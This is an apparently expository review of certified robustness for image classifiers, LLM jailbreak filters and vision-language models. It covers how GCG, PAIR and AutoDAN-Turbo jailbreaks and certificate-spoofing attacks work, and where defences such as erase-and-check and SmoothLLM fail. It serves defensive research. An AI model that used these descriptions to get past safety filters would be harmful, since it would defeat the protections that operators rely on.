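They tested the attack on 500 CIFAR-10 images with σ = 0.25 and 10,000 noisy copies. It overstated the certified radius by a factor of up to 81. With those settings no radius can exceed about 0.80, so the true radius for that image must have been less than 0.01, which made the certificate almost worthless even without the attack. The share of images affected is more informative. The strongest version of the attack inflated the radius by at least half for 28% of the images on which the smoothed model's label stayed the same. Two versions that were harder to detect did so for 7% and 9%.

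An inflated radius matters because adversarial examples become common just beyond the true radius. Dahiya and colleagues cite an ImageNet experiment by Cohen and colleagues in which attacks succeeded 17% of the time at 1.5 times the certified radius and 53% at twice that radius.

NIST publishes 15 statistical tests for random number generators. Three of them reliably detected every version of the attack in samples of a million bits. NIST recommends at least 100 bits for those three tests, but they mostly missed the subtlest versions in samples of up to about 100,000 bits. One version also passed a separate test of whether 5,000 noise values followed a bell curve.

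Dahiya and colleagues want machine learning standards to require several tests of the finished noise, on samples of about 100,000 values. Certifying one CIFAR-10 image with 10,000 noisy copies uses about 31 million random values, far more than these tests need. They warn that the full NIST suite takes hours to run and is impractical during normal operation. They also recommend auditing the code that turns random bits into noise as carefully as any other security-critical component.

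An attacker who can alter the random number generator may also be able to alter the classifier, which would be simpler. Dahiya and colleagues concede that they assume a strong attacker, but cite a precedent. The US National Security Agency promoted a random number generator with a suspected backdoor, and the security company RSA made it the default in a widely used encryption library.

### Whether norm-based certificates are worthwhile

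*Position* argues that certificates may currently provide "more security theater than actual security". Users who see the word "guarantee" may conclude that they need no other protection, although a certificate cannot show whether someone has already tampered with an image. Publishing certificates can also help attackers. *Position* answers the objection that a partial improvement is still an improvement by arguing that a false sense of security could divert effort from better measures. It offers no study of how users read certificates, so this part of the argument is a plausible prediction.

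Mangal and colleagues defend certificates based on Lp distance. They regard resistance to small Lp changes as a minimum requirement for models in security-critical work. They doubt that anyone can formally define when two images mean the same thing. If a second model judged the similarity, an attacker could fool both models at once. They also argue that certification ends the cycle of breaking and patching defences, but they acknowledge that practitioners deploy vulnerable models anyway and that few have adopted certified defences.

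None of the attacks above refutes the argument that robustness to invisible changes is a minimum requirement. A classifier that changes its answer after such a change is unfit for security-critical work, however well it handles rotations. But this minimum is very low. Mangal and colleagues illustrate the field's progress with results for an L2 radius of 36/255, or about 0.14. Spread evenly over a colour image 224 pixels square, a change of that size alters each value by less than a tenth of a grey level. A model without a certificate may also be robust, since certificates often understate the distance to the nearest adversarial example.

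Certification ends the cycle of attack and defence within the certified radius, provided the software is sound. The attacks by Ghiasi, Cullen, Vo and their colleagues all had to change images by more than that radius. Rounding errors and bad random numbers have produced false certificates, but these are ordinary software faults with known remedies. The cycle has continued outside the radius, where attackers spoofed certificates in 2020 and did so again in 2026 against a stronger defence.

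The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest, because a certificate can serve different purposes. Before deploying a model, developers can measure its certified accuracy on test images with known labels. Mangal and colleagues prove that no attacker who stays within the radius can push the model's accuracy below this figure on images of the same kind, as long as changes that small never alter the true label. Spoofed certificates do not affect this measurement because a wrong label never counts towards certified accuracy.

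Once the model is in use, the correct labels for its inputs are not available. Mangal and colleagues state a theorem that an input which passes certification "is not an adversarial example", but the proof assumes that the attacker changed the original image by no more than the certified radius. Ghiasi and colleagues' black swan does not refute the theorem, because the attacker had changed that image by more than the radius. A service that accepts images from strangers has no originals to compare them with, so it cannot check whether the assumption holds. *Position* is therefore right that a certificate shown beside an individual answer is poor evidence that the answer is correct.

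## Certificates against text jailbreaks

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Tokens are discrete, so methods for certifying text delete, hide or replace parts of a prompt instead of adding Gaussian noise. The task is easier than with images in one respect, because attackers want a safety filter to make only one kind of mistake, which is to label a harmful request safe. A certificate therefore has to protect only the label "harmful". It starts from a plainly harmful request and guarantees that the filter will still catch it after any alteration within a stated limit.

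### Erase-and-check

*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method called erase-and-check. It runs a safety filter on the whole prompt, then removes up to d tokens from the end, one at a time, and runs the filter again after each removal. If the filter flags any version, the method labels the prompt harmful.

Suppose an attacker adds three meaningless words to a request to forge a signature, each word is one token and d is 3. The filter then reads four versions:

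1. forge a doctor's signature lamp orchard seven
2. forge a doctor's signature lamp orchard
3. forge a doctor's signature lamp
4. forge a doctor's signature

The last version is the original request. If the filter flags it, the method flags the attacked prompt, whichever three words the attacker chose and even if the filter misses the first three versions. The defender doesn't need to know the exact length of the addition, provided it is at most d. Unlike an altered image, the attacked prompt still contains the original.

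The certified detection rate is therefore the filter's accuracy on unmodified harmful requests. Kumar and colleagues measured this on AdvBench, a public collection of harmful requests. The rate was 92% with the language model Llama 2 as the filter and 100% with DistilBERT, a much smaller model that they had trained on requests from the same collection. For comparison, they cite an earlier result in which adding 20 tokens to the end of harmful prompts cut GPT-3.5's accuracy on them to as low as 16%.

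Raising d doesn't lower the certified rate, but it creates more chances for a false alarm. The question "How do I kill a process on Linux?" is harmless, but a filter might flag "How do I kill a". Kumar and colleagues therefore also trained DistilBERT on shortened safe prompts. With d at 20, the method passed 97% of safe prompts with Llama 2 and 98% with DistilBERT.

The number of checks depends on where the attacker may add tokens. For a 30-token prompt with d = 20, covering tokens added at the end takes 21 checks. If the attacker can insert one unbroken block anywhere, the number rises to 411. If the added tokens can be scattered through the prompt, it exceeds a billion, though Kumar and colleagues knew of no attack of that kind. One of the faster versions they tested checked a random 30% of the shortened prompts and still caught more than 90% of attacked prompts, but it has no guarantee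 because it may skip the shortened prompt with exactly the attacker's tokens removed.

### SmoothLLM and its assumption about attacks

*SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) applies voting to the model's answers. It makes several copies of the prompt and randomly changes a fixed percentage of the characters in each. The language model answers every copy, and a judge labels each answer as a jailbreak or not. *SmoothLLM* then returns one of the answers with the majority label.

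The idea came from a weakness in GCG, an attack that automatically searches for a string of characters to add to a harmful request. GCG succeeded 98% of the time against the model Vicuna, but randomly changing 10% of the added characters could reduce its success rate to below 1%.

Robey and colleagues turned this observation into a guarantee by assuming that an attack is "k-unstable", meaning that it fails if at least k characters of the added string change and succeeds otherwise. This assumption let them calculate the chance that a vote stops the attack. Their attack prompts for Llama 2 averaged 168 characters, 95 of them in the added string. Changing 10% of a prompt that long means picking 16 characters at random. If k is 8, the attack fails on one scrambled copy about 78% of the time, and a vote over ten copies stops it about 99% of the time.

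The SmoothLLM guarantee is much weaker than the one for smoothed image classifiers, which covers every change within the radius. It covers only attacks that stop working when enough characters change, and a defender can't tell from an incoming prompt whether it contains such an attack. A jailbreak in ordinary prose may still work after many typing errors. PAIR uses one language model to write and refine natural-sounding jailbreaks for another, and SmoothLLM only halved its success rate against Vicuna and GPT-4.

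### Attacks that fade gradually

In November 2025 Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested the assumption directly. They scrambled increasing numbers of characters in GCG and PAIR attacks on Llama 2 and Vicuna. The success rate didn't suddenly drop to zero at some k. It decayed roughly exponentially. For GCG on Llama 2, with a run of k neighbouring characters replaced, their fitted curve was

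success rate ≈ 0.165 × e^(−0.112k) + 0.043

At k = 10 this gives about 10%. The constant at the end keeps the curve from falling below 4%, however many characters change.

They replaced the old assumption with a probabilistic one. An attack is "(k, ε)-unstable" if it succeeds with probability at most ε once at least k characters have changed. The chance that one scrambled copy stops the attack is at least (1 − ε) times the chance that the scrambling changes at least k characters of the added string. In their worked example, an organisation tolerates ε = 0.05, and a curve fitted to scattered changes gives k = 6. They recommend ten copies to stop at least 95% of attacks, though by their formula ten would stop more than 99.9%.

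That figure is too optimistic, because the formula needs ε for each attack prompt, while the fitted curve averages over many prompts. Suppose one attack prompt in twenty survives almost any scrambling and the other nineteen always fail. The average success rate is then 5%, but no amount of voting will stop the one that survives, so the defence stops 95% of attacks rather than 99.9%. Kumarappan and Mehrotra also assume that the attacker doesn't adapt to the scrambling, and they tested only models with about 7 billion parameters, which are small by current standards.

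### Disrupt-and-Rectify

Scrambled text also confuses the model when the request is harmless. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (Lin, Niu and colleagues, 2026) adds a step that rewrites each scrambled copy as normal text before the model answers, for instance by correcting the spelling or paraphrasing it.

Their theorem concerns the vote. Let α be the chance that the model refuses one treated copy of an attack prompt. With N copies, the vote ends in refusal with probability at least 1 − ε if

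α ≥ ½ + √(ln(1/ε) / 2N)

For ten copies and a 95% guarantee, the formula requires an α of at least 0.89. Lin and colleagues call this bound tight, but an exact calculation shows that 0.70 is enough. They also recommend a faster setting with two copies, for which the formula requires an α of 1.37. Because α is a probability and can't exceed 1, the theorem doesn't support a 95% guarantee in that setting.

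The larger limitation is that the theorem assumes a value for α. Voting makes the defence more reliable if most treated copies of an attack already fail, but it helps the attacker if most of them succeed. A certificate ought to establish whether α is high enough for an attack nobody has seen yet, but the theorem leaves that to measurement.

Lin and colleagues measured how well several defences worked. These are their results for Vicuna, using the version of their own defence that learns which repair to apply. AutoDAN-Turbo is an attack that combines different jailbreak strategies.

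| Defence | GCG success | PAIR success | AutoDAN-Turbo success | Harmless instructions followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.2% | 98% | 80% | 38.1% |
| Erase-and-check | 0% | 6% | 37% | 19.3% |
| SmoothLLM | 8.6% | 52% | 52% | 19.8% |
| Disrupt-and-Rectify | 0% | 20% | 38% | 36.7% |

Disrupt-and-Rectify kept nearly all of the model's usefulness, which is an improvement. All three defences did far better against GCG's added strings than against AutoDAN-Turbo. Erase-and-check also halved the share of instructions that Vicuna followed, which is hard to reconcile with the 97% of safe prompts that passed in the original tests. The version that Lin and colleagues describe searches exhaustively over substrings, which may partly explain the difference because it gives the filter more chances to flag a safe prompt by mistake.

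### The knapsack bound

Chen and colleagues wanted a guarantee that doesn't depend on how attacks behave. They first attacked existing defences with full knowledge of how each one worked, and most of the deterministic defences were near 0% robust. Randomised defences still held 62% to 88% of the time, but Chen and colleagues think those figures overstate robustness because random noise hinders the attacker's search.

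Their certificate, like the one for images, uses a vote over noisy copies. In the simplest version, the noise masks each token independently with probability β. Another model tries to restore the text, and a safety filter labels the result. Let p be the share of noisy copies of a harmful request that the filter flags. The attacker may replace any d tokens, and the defender needs to know how low the flagged share could fall.

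Chen and colleagues treat this as a knapsack problem, the standard puzzle of choosing which items to pack in a bag. Each possible noisy copy is an item. Its weight is its probability under the original prompt, and its value is its probability under the altered prompt. The defender knows that the flagged items have a total weight of p. The worst filter consistent with this is the one whose flagged items have the least total value. It is easy to find by packing the items with the lowest value for their weight first. This is the same reasoning that Neyman and Pearson's result provided for images, applied to a list of texts.

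With masking, there are only two kinds of item. If the masks happen to cover all d replaced tokens, nobody can tell whether the copy came from the original or the altered prompt, so the filter treats both alike. This happens with probability βᵈ. In every other copy at least one of those tokens is visible, and the altered prompt could never have produced that copy. The worst filter puts as many of its flags as possible on these copies, where they are useless against the attack. They make up 1 − βᵈ of the total, so the flagged share after the attack is at least

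p_adv ≥ p − (1 − βᵈ)

If the right-hand side is zero or less, there is no guarantee. With β = 0.25, the formula guarantees these shares:

| Flagged before the attack | 1 token replaced | 2 tokens | 3 tokens | 4 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 15% | none | none | none |
| 99% | 24% | 5.25% | 0.56% | none |
| 99.9% | 24.9% | 6.15% | 1.46% | 0.29% |
| 100% | 25% | 6.25% | 1.56% | 0.39% |

None of these reaches 50%, so a filter that decides by majority couldn't be certified against even one replaced word. Chen and colleagues therefore need their low threshold of 0.000046.

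They also analysed noise that replaces tokens with random ones from the vocabulary. For the same p and β, this gives a radius at least as large as masking does, unless β is extremely high. The advantage shrinks as the vocabulary grows, and with the 50,257-token vocabulary used in their experiments, the two radii were usually equal.

Both kinds of noise treat every token alike, so they often hide the few words that make a request recognisably harmful. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) describes a scheme that always keeps the tokens that give a prompt its structure and randomly selects among those that carry its meaning. A certificate for such a scheme has to allow for an attacker who gets their own words classed as structure, because the noise would never hide those words.

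### Radii of two to six tokens

Chen and colleagues certified 50 requests from AdvBench, using a million noisy copies of each. The full set of experiments ran for about two weeks on eight data-centre chips. With random token replacement, the average certified radius was 2.02 tokens with GPT-4o as the filter and 1.02 with Vicuna.

They also tested a setting designed for added endings. The defender keeps the first ten tokens of the request fixed, adds 20 repetitions of a padding string to the end, and applies noise to everything after the fixed part. Llama-3-8B reached an average radius of 6.41 tokens in this setting. The radius counts how many tokens an attacker may replace within the noisy region, not how many they may add.

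Chen and colleagues give no false-alarm rate for harmless prompts other than those they used to choose the threshold, so it is unknown how often these filters would raise false alarms in use.

AdvBench requests are short, so removing a few tokens can make them harmless. For each request, Chen and colleagues estimated the smallest set of tokens whose removal would leave nothing harmful in it. By that estimate, a request stays harmful within an average radius of only 2.12 tokens, so the GPT-4o filter's certified radius of two tokens was already close to the largest useful value. When they repeated each request five times to make it longer, the estimate rose to 14.60, but the certified radius for Llama-3-8B reached only 6.62.

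A larger radius can be a bad sign. With GPT-4o restoring the masked text for a Llama-3-8B filter, the average radius was 2.76, above the estimated limit. GPT-4o could apparently guess a harmful request from its context after the harmful words were gone, so the filter kept flagging prompts that may no longer have asked for anything harmful.

### Certifying a filter or an answer

Erase-and-check and the experiments of Chen and colleagues certify a filter's label on the prompt, while SmoothLLM and Disrupt-and-Rectify are meant to certify the model's answer, which is what users care about.

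A model's answer is much harder to certify than a filter's decision. In principle the knapsack bound applies to answers too, with p as the share of noisy copies that lead to a safe answer. But even in the best case in the table above, where every copy led to a safe answer before the attack, replacing one token cuts the guaranteed share to 25%. A filter with a very low threshold would still block the prompt, but a model that answers a single noisy copy could give a safe answer as little as a quarter of the time, and the attacker can ask again.

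Certifying answers also requires a way to decide which ones are safe. Robey and colleagues found that when a question was heavily scrambled, the model often replied that it was a series of unrelated words, and that several widely used judges count such replies as jailbreaks. Chen and colleagues describe a narrower option, certifying that the model won't begin its answer with "sure", the opening that many automated attacks aim for. That threat model excludes attackers who aim for a different opening.

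A filter certificate doesn't cover what the model writes in response to a prompt that the filter passes. The filter may miss some harmful prompts even without an attack. Chen and colleagues state that their guarantees don't certify a whole deployed system.

### Rephrased requests and endings that change the meaning

Someone who wants to know how to pick a lock can also ask how to open a door without its key. The two questions share hardly any words, so the second is far outside a radius of two or six tokens around the first. Adding one word at the start of a prompt also moves every later token by one place, and Chen and colleagues don't cover insertions or deletions. Erase-and-check does cover insertions, but only if removing the added words leaves the original request, so it doesn't cover rephrasing.

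If the filter classifies the rephrased request as harmful, that request can also have a certificate, which covers small changes to the new wording. But whether the filter does so depends on its ordinary accuracy, which none of these theorems guarantees.

*Breaking the Assumptions*, an audit from August 2026, found this pattern in practice. It tested erase-and-check on attacks that work through meaning, such as giving the model a persona to play. Deleting up to half of a prompt, 198 tokens on average, made no difference, because no single stretch of text contained the attack. The theorem remained true, but its condition failed in 15.72% of the records. In those records, the defence missed 32.16% of the successful jailbreaks.

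Long endings cause a different problem because they can change what a prompt asks for. Chen and colleagues give the example of a dangerous question followed by "Do not answer this". A person might reasonably consider the whole prompt harmless, and the filter built by Chen and colleagues labelled a similar prompt safe. Erase-and-check is designed to flag such a prompt because the question is still harmful without the ending.

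A guarantee against every possible ending therefore requires a filter that ignores endings. In the setting where an attacker adds an ending to the request, Chen and colleagues could make the certified radius as large as they liked by increasing the share of tokens replaced. The radius was 6.41 tokens with a quarter of the tokens replaced and 11.47 with half replaced. It was infinite with all of them replaced, because the filter then judged every request only by its first ten tokens.

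## Certificates for the image input of a vision-language model

Gaussian noise doesn't work on words, but it does work on the image given to a vision-language model with its prompt. If the attacker can change only the image, researchers can therefore use the same voting method and radius formula as for image classifiers. However, the method counts votes for labels, and these models generate sentences. If every possible answer were a separate label, there would be astronomically many labels, and two refusals worded differently would split the vote.

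### Voting on judged answers

Seferis and colleagues sort the answers into a few groups before counting them. The version they tested works as follows:

1. The software makes many noisy copies of the image and leaves the text prompt unchanged.
2. The vision-language model answers the prompt once for each copy.
3. A judge model labels each answer harmful or harmless.
4. The software counts the labels and computes a radius from the lower bound on the winner's share.

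Together, the vision-language model and the judge form an ordinary classifier with two labels, so the theorem for image classifiers applies unchanged. If the judge labels most answers harmless, no change to the image within the radius can reverse that majority. The certificate is mainly intended for harmful requests that the model refuses, and is meant to show that the system will keep refusing however an attacker alters the image within the radius. This guarantee is worst-case over images, with a small chance of error from the sampling.

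Seferis and colleagues describe two other versions. A model that controls a robot may have a fixed list of commands, such as moving forward or opening the gripper, and each command can serve as a label. For general questions, the judge groups answers that mean the same thing, and the software returns one answer from the largest group. The theorem about judge errors covers only two groups of answers. They call the extension to more groups straightforward but don't work it out.

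As they acknowledge, the harmful-or-harmless version produces a label instead of the original model's answer. As with text, an operator who shows users the answer to a single noisy copy gets much weaker protection. For example, if 94% of the answers are harmless and σ is 0.5, an attacker who changes the image by an L2 distance of 0.5 could cut that share to about 71%.

### Errors by the judge

The judge will sometimes be wrong. Let q be the share of answers it labels harmless, p the share that really are harmless, and e its error rate. The judge gets some harmless answers wrong and mistakes some harmful ones for harmless, so q = p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e. Solving for p gives the correction that Seferis and colleagues use:

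p = (q − e) / (1 − 2e)

If q is 0.90 and e is 0.05, p is 0.85/0.90, or about 0.944. With σ = 0.5, the radius rises from 0.64 to 0.80 because the judge's random mistakes pull any share towards one half. If 90% of the labels are harmless, the true share must therefore be higher.

The formula therefore requires the judge's actual error rate, and overestimating that rate to be cautious is dangerous. If the operator in this example assumes an error rate of 10%, p comes out as 1 and the radius as infinite. Seferis and colleagues also prove a safer rule for when the error rate is unknown. If e is below one half and the lower bound on q is above one half, that bound is also a valid lower bound on p, so the operator can skip the correction.

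Both results assume that the judge errs at the same fixed rate on harmful and harmless answers. Suppose instead that it never flags a harmless answer but misses 40% of harmful ones. If 60% of a model's answers are harmful, the judge labels 64% of all answers harmless, because it adds the 24% it missed to the 40% that are harmless. Both of its error rates are below one half, but the certificate would certify a harmless majority even though most of the answers are harmful.

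The assumption also excludes errors that an attacker can steer. An attacker who chooses the image can influence what the model writes. If an altered image leads to harmful answers of a kind that the judge usually misses, the judge's error rate on them may be well above one half, even if it did well on a test set. The judge in the experiments was given only the answer, so it couldn't use the request or the image to recognise a harmful reply.

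Without any assumption about the judge's accuracy, the certificate still guarantees that this particular judge will label most of the answers within the radius harmless, but it does not guarantee that they are harmless.

### Tests on LLaVA

Seferis and colleagues tested the method on LLaVA 1.6, an openly available vision-language model, with Google's 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 as the judge. They set σ to 0.5 and each certificate's error rate to 0.001. The 40 harmful requests came from Qi and co-authors, who had shown that a single altered image can make a model comply with many requests it would normally refuse. The requests ranged from a Facebook post arguing that the earth is flat to instructions for robbing a bank.

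With 10,000 noisy copies, the average certified radius was similar to those of image classifiers. But one of the four requests with individually plotted results could not be certified, because the model gave mostly harmful answers to the noisy copies even without an attacker. Smoothing can preserve a refusal only if the model already refuses most of the time.

Every vote requires a complete written answer, so the number of copies matters more than it does for a classifier. With 100 copies, the average radius was about half that with 10,000, and certified accuracy fell by about 15%. Seferis and colleagues say such savings come "with minimal loss", which is hard to accept when the radius is halved. Their formula for predicting the loss is still useful, because it matched the measurements well and lets an operator tell from a few copies that a request will probably fail, before running thousands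 more.

Four A100 data-centre chips could process up to about 50 copies in parallel, which took 1.6 seconds in total. Processing 100 copies took 2.8 seconds, and 1,000 took about 38 seconds. These times assume that the chips are otherwise idle. Seferis and colleagues note that a commercial service may already be using the chips' full capacity for other users' queries, in which case the extra copies would add noticeably more processing time.

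The experiments measured radii and did not test how often attacks succeed against the smoothed system. Seferis and colleagues repeated them with other noise levels, other images and the model Llama 3.2, which gave harmless answers to noisy copies more consistently. They state that the certificates cover only the kinds of image change that earlier smoothing methods covered, chiefly those within a limited distance, and don't cover changes to the text. Delattre and colleagues consider the lack of text coverage a serious gap because an attacker can change the image and text together.

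### Smoothing the image encoder

In many vision-language models, an image encoder turns the picture into lists of numbers called features, which a language model reads along with the prompt. *Feature-Space Smoothing* (Xia, Ding and colleagues, 2026) certifies only the encoder, which avoids generating a full answer for every noisy copy of the picture and doesn't require a judge.

The smoothed encoder averages the features of many noisy copies of an image. The certificate bounds how far an attacker can turn this average away from the features of the original image. The bound is stated in cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

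The first step is to compute a score S, which plays the part of the vote share. If c is the average cosine similarity between the features of the noisy copies and those of the original, then S = (1 + c)/2. For any change to the image of L2 size at most d, the similarity is at least

2Φ(Φ⁻¹(S) − d/σ) − 1

Suppose σ is 0.5 and c is 0.9, so S is 0.95. A change of size 0.25 then leaves a similarity of at least 0.75, and a change of size 0.5 leaves at least 0.48. Like the guarantee for a vote, this one covers the worst possible change within the limit, but the software can only estimate S from samples.

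Ordinary encoders handle noise badly, so Xia and colleagues added a small network that removes noise from the image and another that corrects the features afterwards. They counted an image as protected as long as the guaranteed similarity stayed above 0.5. With both additions, the average radius at σ = 0.5 rose from 0.10 to 0.46 for CLIP, a widely used encoder, and from 0.13 to 0.51 and 0.01 to 0.36 for two others.

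The guarantee is conservative. Fewer than 1% of images had a certificate even for a change of size 0.75, but in direct attacks on CLIP's features, 98% kept a similarity above 0.5 after a change of size 2. At size 8, only 5.4% stayed above 0.5.

### Stable features and safe answers

A similarity of 0.5 has no fixed effect on the final answer, but in some tasks the similarity needed to guarantee the same answer can be calculated. Suppose a model picks the caption whose features best match an image. The correct caption has a similarity of 0.30 to the image, the next-best caption has 0.28, and the two captions have a similarity of 0.8 to each other. Xia and colleagues' formula then guarantees the same choice only if the altered image's features keep a similarity above 0.9995 to the original's.

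Certified results depend heavily on the task. CLIP with both additions kept a certified accuracy of 79% at radius 0.25 when choosing among 50 well-separated categories of photograph. In a caption-matching test, where many captions were nearly alike, certified accuracy at the same radius was 10.8%, although that test used less noise.

No such formula exists when a language model writes the answer. Xia and colleagues certified the encoder and then measured what happened to the answers under attack. In one test, LLaVA 1.5 classified 500 images that the FOA attack had altered to make it name a chosen wrong category. The attack could change each colour value by up to 16/255, far outside the certified radii. FARE and TeCoA are image encoders that other researchers had trained on adversarial examples.

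| Encoder | Average feature similarity under attack | Correct answers | Attacker's chosen answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.437 | 3.8% | 81.0% |
| FARE | 0.521 | 24.8% | 39.8% |
| TeCoA | 0.626 | 29.0% | 20.0% |
| Original, smoothed | 0.600 | 87.2% | 0.2% |
| TeCoA, smoothed | 0.714 | 58.8% | 0.8% |

Smoothing the original encoder worked very well here, but the table also shows that feature similarity is a poor predictor of whether the model answers correctly. TeCoA's features moved less than those of the smoothed original, yet the model was right only a third as often with TeCoA. Xia and colleagues suggest that training on adversarial examples had shifted TeCoA's features, making them harder for the language model to interpret.

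The 87.2% is a measurement, and a stronger attack might lower it. Doubling the permitted change reduced accuracy with the smoothed original encoder to 35.2%. For speed, the smoothing averaged only eight noisy copies, which added about 0.36 seconds per image. The theorem concerns the average over all possible noise, so it doesn't strictly apply to an average of eight copies.

None of these tests involved a harmful request. The model had to write captions, name categories or answer multiple-choice questions, and the attacks tried to make it misread the image. A certificate for the encoder is relevant to such attacks, but a jailbreak can succeed even when the model reads the image correctly. If an image contains written instructions that the model should refuse to follow, an accurate encoding still passes them to the rest of the model. Xia and colleagues acknowledge that their certificates may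 not cover open-ended answers.

### Certifying a distance between responses

In *CeTAD*, Yin, Liu and colleagues (2025) try to connect the certificate more directly to what the model writes. They define a distance between a malicious response and the intended one, because they think ordinary cosine similarity misses subtle differences. They apply randomized smoothing to this distance, so the certificate concerns a number instead of a label. They add the noise, which is Gaussian or another standard type, to the model's internal representation. They present the result as a formal guarantee against changes to an image's pixels or structure.

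Limiting how far an answer can be from the intended one removes the need to sort every answer into one of two groups, but it doesn't exclude a harmful answer that the distance measure scores as close to the intended one. When noise is added inside the model, the guarantee limits changes to the internal representation. Converting this into a limit on changes to the image requires a bound on how strongly the encoder can amplify small changes in the pixels.

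### Averages over generated images

In *Retention Score*, Li, Chen and Ho (2024) introduced a score of the same name that uses new images instead of noisy copies. An image-generating model produces pictures similar to a given one, the vision-language model responds to each picture paired with a set of prompts, and a judge estimates the probability that each response is toxic. For each response, the software subtracts the toxic probability from the non-toxic one, counts negative results as zero and multiplies by √(π/2), about 1.25. The score is the average of these values over all the pictures and prompts. A second score does the same with paraphrased prompts.

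Li and colleagues call the score a conditional robustness certificate. Their theorem is that, as the number of generated pictures approaches infinity, changing the original image by less than the score cannot make the response toxic for any prompt that started out non-toxic.

An average cannot support a guarantee for every prompt. Suppose the judge is certain that every response to one prompt is non-toxic, which contributes 1.25. For a second prompt, the probabilities are 0.51 and 0.49, which contributes only 0.025. The average is 0.64, but a tiny change to the image could change which outcome is more likely for the second prompt. The score is better understood as a statistical measure of how much margin a model has on typical inputs.

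It is still useful for comparing models. Li and colleagues found that its ranking of three open models agreed with the success rates of actual attacks, and that it took as little as a thirtieth of the computing time. It also works on commercial models whose internals are secret. The score of Google's Gemini varied with its safety settings, and GPT-4V scored about the same as Gemini on medium settings. Most vision-language models were less robust than the plain language models they were built from.

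### Changes of shape and style

The certificates above either limit the size of a change or average over generated images. Yang, Montague and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models*, instead certify robustness to changes that a person would describe in words, such as a different shape, style or background. Their method applies to models like CLIP, which don't write answers but label an image by comparing its features with those of several captions.

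The user describes the change with two captions, such as "a photo of gyoza" and "a photo of triangular gyoza". The features of the two captions define a plane. The software rotates the part of the image's features that lies in this plane towards the second caption and leaves the rest unchanged. The difference between two labels' scores always has the form A cos φ + B sin φ + C, where φ is the angle of rotation. Solving for the angles where this difference is zero shows exactly where the label can change. In one example, a photograph of gyoza keeps its label for the first 77% of the way towards "triangular", after which the label changes to "samosa".

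The calculation is exact and needs no random sampling, but it covers only one path through the features. A real photograph of a triangular dumpling may have features that lie off the path. Yang and colleagues therefore also certify everything within a certain distance of the path. They let the user choose that distance, because measuring it for real photographs would require more annotation.

They checked the paths against sequences of real photographs by comparing how much of each kept the original label. For paths defined by captions, the average difference ranged from zero to about 27 percentage points, depending on the dataset and the kind of change. These paths usually did better than the existing method, a straight blend between two photographs. But the check was not fully independent, because they had used the vision-language model itself to order the photographs. They also point out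 that a difference of zero may mean only that the label never changed along the sequence, which is little evidence of whether the method can find the point where a label does change.

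## Certificates for text and image changed together

The caption "Look how many people love you" is kind over a photograph of a cheering crowd and cruel over one of an empty desert. A safety filter that checks only the caption or only the photograph would miss the cruelty, because neither is harmful on its own. Delattre and colleagues take this caption from Hateful Memes, a public collection, as an example of harm that appears only when text and image are combined. Because the filter has to judge the two together, a useful certificate has to cover changes to both.

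### Why two certificates do not add up to one

Delattre and colleagues point out in their conference slides that an image certificate holds only while the text stays the same, and vice versa. An attacker who changes both produces an input that neither certificate covers. Applying the two certificates in turn doesn't help, because the text certificate was computed for the original image, and the filter may be much closer to changing its answer after the attacker has changed the image. KRACK exploited a similar gap between two parts of WPA2 that each had a valid proof.

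Delattre and colleagues support this with a counterexample about the worst possible filter. As in the earlier certificates, the worst filter spends its "unsafe" labels on noisy copies that are common around the original input and rare around the altered one. Let γ be how many times likelier a noisy copy is after the attack than before. If the noise on the text and the noise on the image are independent, the two ratios multiply, so their logarithms add:

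log γ = log γ_text + rz − r²/2

The distance the attacker moves the image is r, the noisy image's position along the direction of that move is z, and σ is 1. The worst filter flags every pair whose log γ is below some cutoff.

Suppose the noisy text can come out in only two ways, a and b. Before the attack a has a probability of 80% and b 20%, and the attack reverses these. With r = 1, the worst filter flags pairs containing a up to some image position, but flags pairs containing b only up to a position 2.77 lower. Separate analyses give one cutoff for text and one for images, each applied without regard to the other, so they never consider this filter. (The printed counterexample gives a a ratio of exactly 1 and b a much larger one. With only two outcomes the probabilities would then add up to more than 1, but a ratio below 1 for a repairs it.)

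### MMCert and votes on fragments

An earlier method, *MMCert* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024), avoided the difficulty by measuring changes to every input in the same way. It splits each input into elements, such as pixels or video frames, and lets the attacker change, add or delete a limited number in each. It then draws many random subsets, each with a fixed number of elements from every input, runs the model on each subset and combines the results by vote. If the subsets are small, most contain nothing the attacker touched, so the attacker can change only a minority of the votes.

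The MMCert paper tested its method on clips of people expressing emotions, each with 108 video frames and 79,380 audio frames. Each vote used five video frames and 1,000 audio frames. When the attacker could modify eight frames of each kind, MMCert guaranteed a correct answer for more than 40% of the clips, while an older method that sampled from both inputs as a single pool guaranteed none.

With ten modified frames of each kind, MMCert's figure also fell to zero, partly because the model voted only 100 times. That was too few votes to establish the lead of about 93 percentage points that the winning label would have needed. MMCert still certified more than 40% of clips when attackers could only add ten frames of each kind, and more than 60% when they could only delete ten of each.

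Wang and colleagues also certified a model that finds the road in paired colour and depth images, but they didn't test their method on text. It suits inputs with plenty of repetition, such as a face that looks angry in nearly every frame. The meaning of a meme may depend on one word and one part of the picture. If each subset keeps half of the text and half of the image, only a quarter of the subsets contain both that word and that part of the picture.

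Delattre and colleagues tried this kind of voting on about 100 hateful memes that their safety filter flags when given the whole meme. On average, the filter flagged 12% of the subsets that kept half of each input and 1.8% of those that kept a twentieth. The method still didn't work when they kept the whole image and a fifth of the text, or the whole text and a fifth of the image.

They report that no meme exceeded the certification threshold in any of these tests. That can't be true at the 0.000046 threshold they use for their own method, because an average of 12% means at least one meme reached 12%. They may have required a majority here instead, which would make the comparison unequal. MMCert would also have had trouble at the lower threshold. When half of the text is kept, a changed word appears in half of the subsets, so a meme gets no guarantee unless the filter flags more than 50%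 of its subsets.

### One worst case for both inputs

Delattre and colleagues keep both inputs whole and apply a different kind of noise to each. Their software makes 10,000 noisy copies of the pair. It adds Gaussian noise to the image in each copy, then cleans up the image with a denoising model. Each token in the part of the text open to attack has a probability β, normally 0.25, of being replaced with a random one. The filter labels every copy, and the software computes p, a 99% confidence lower bound on the share labelled unsafe.

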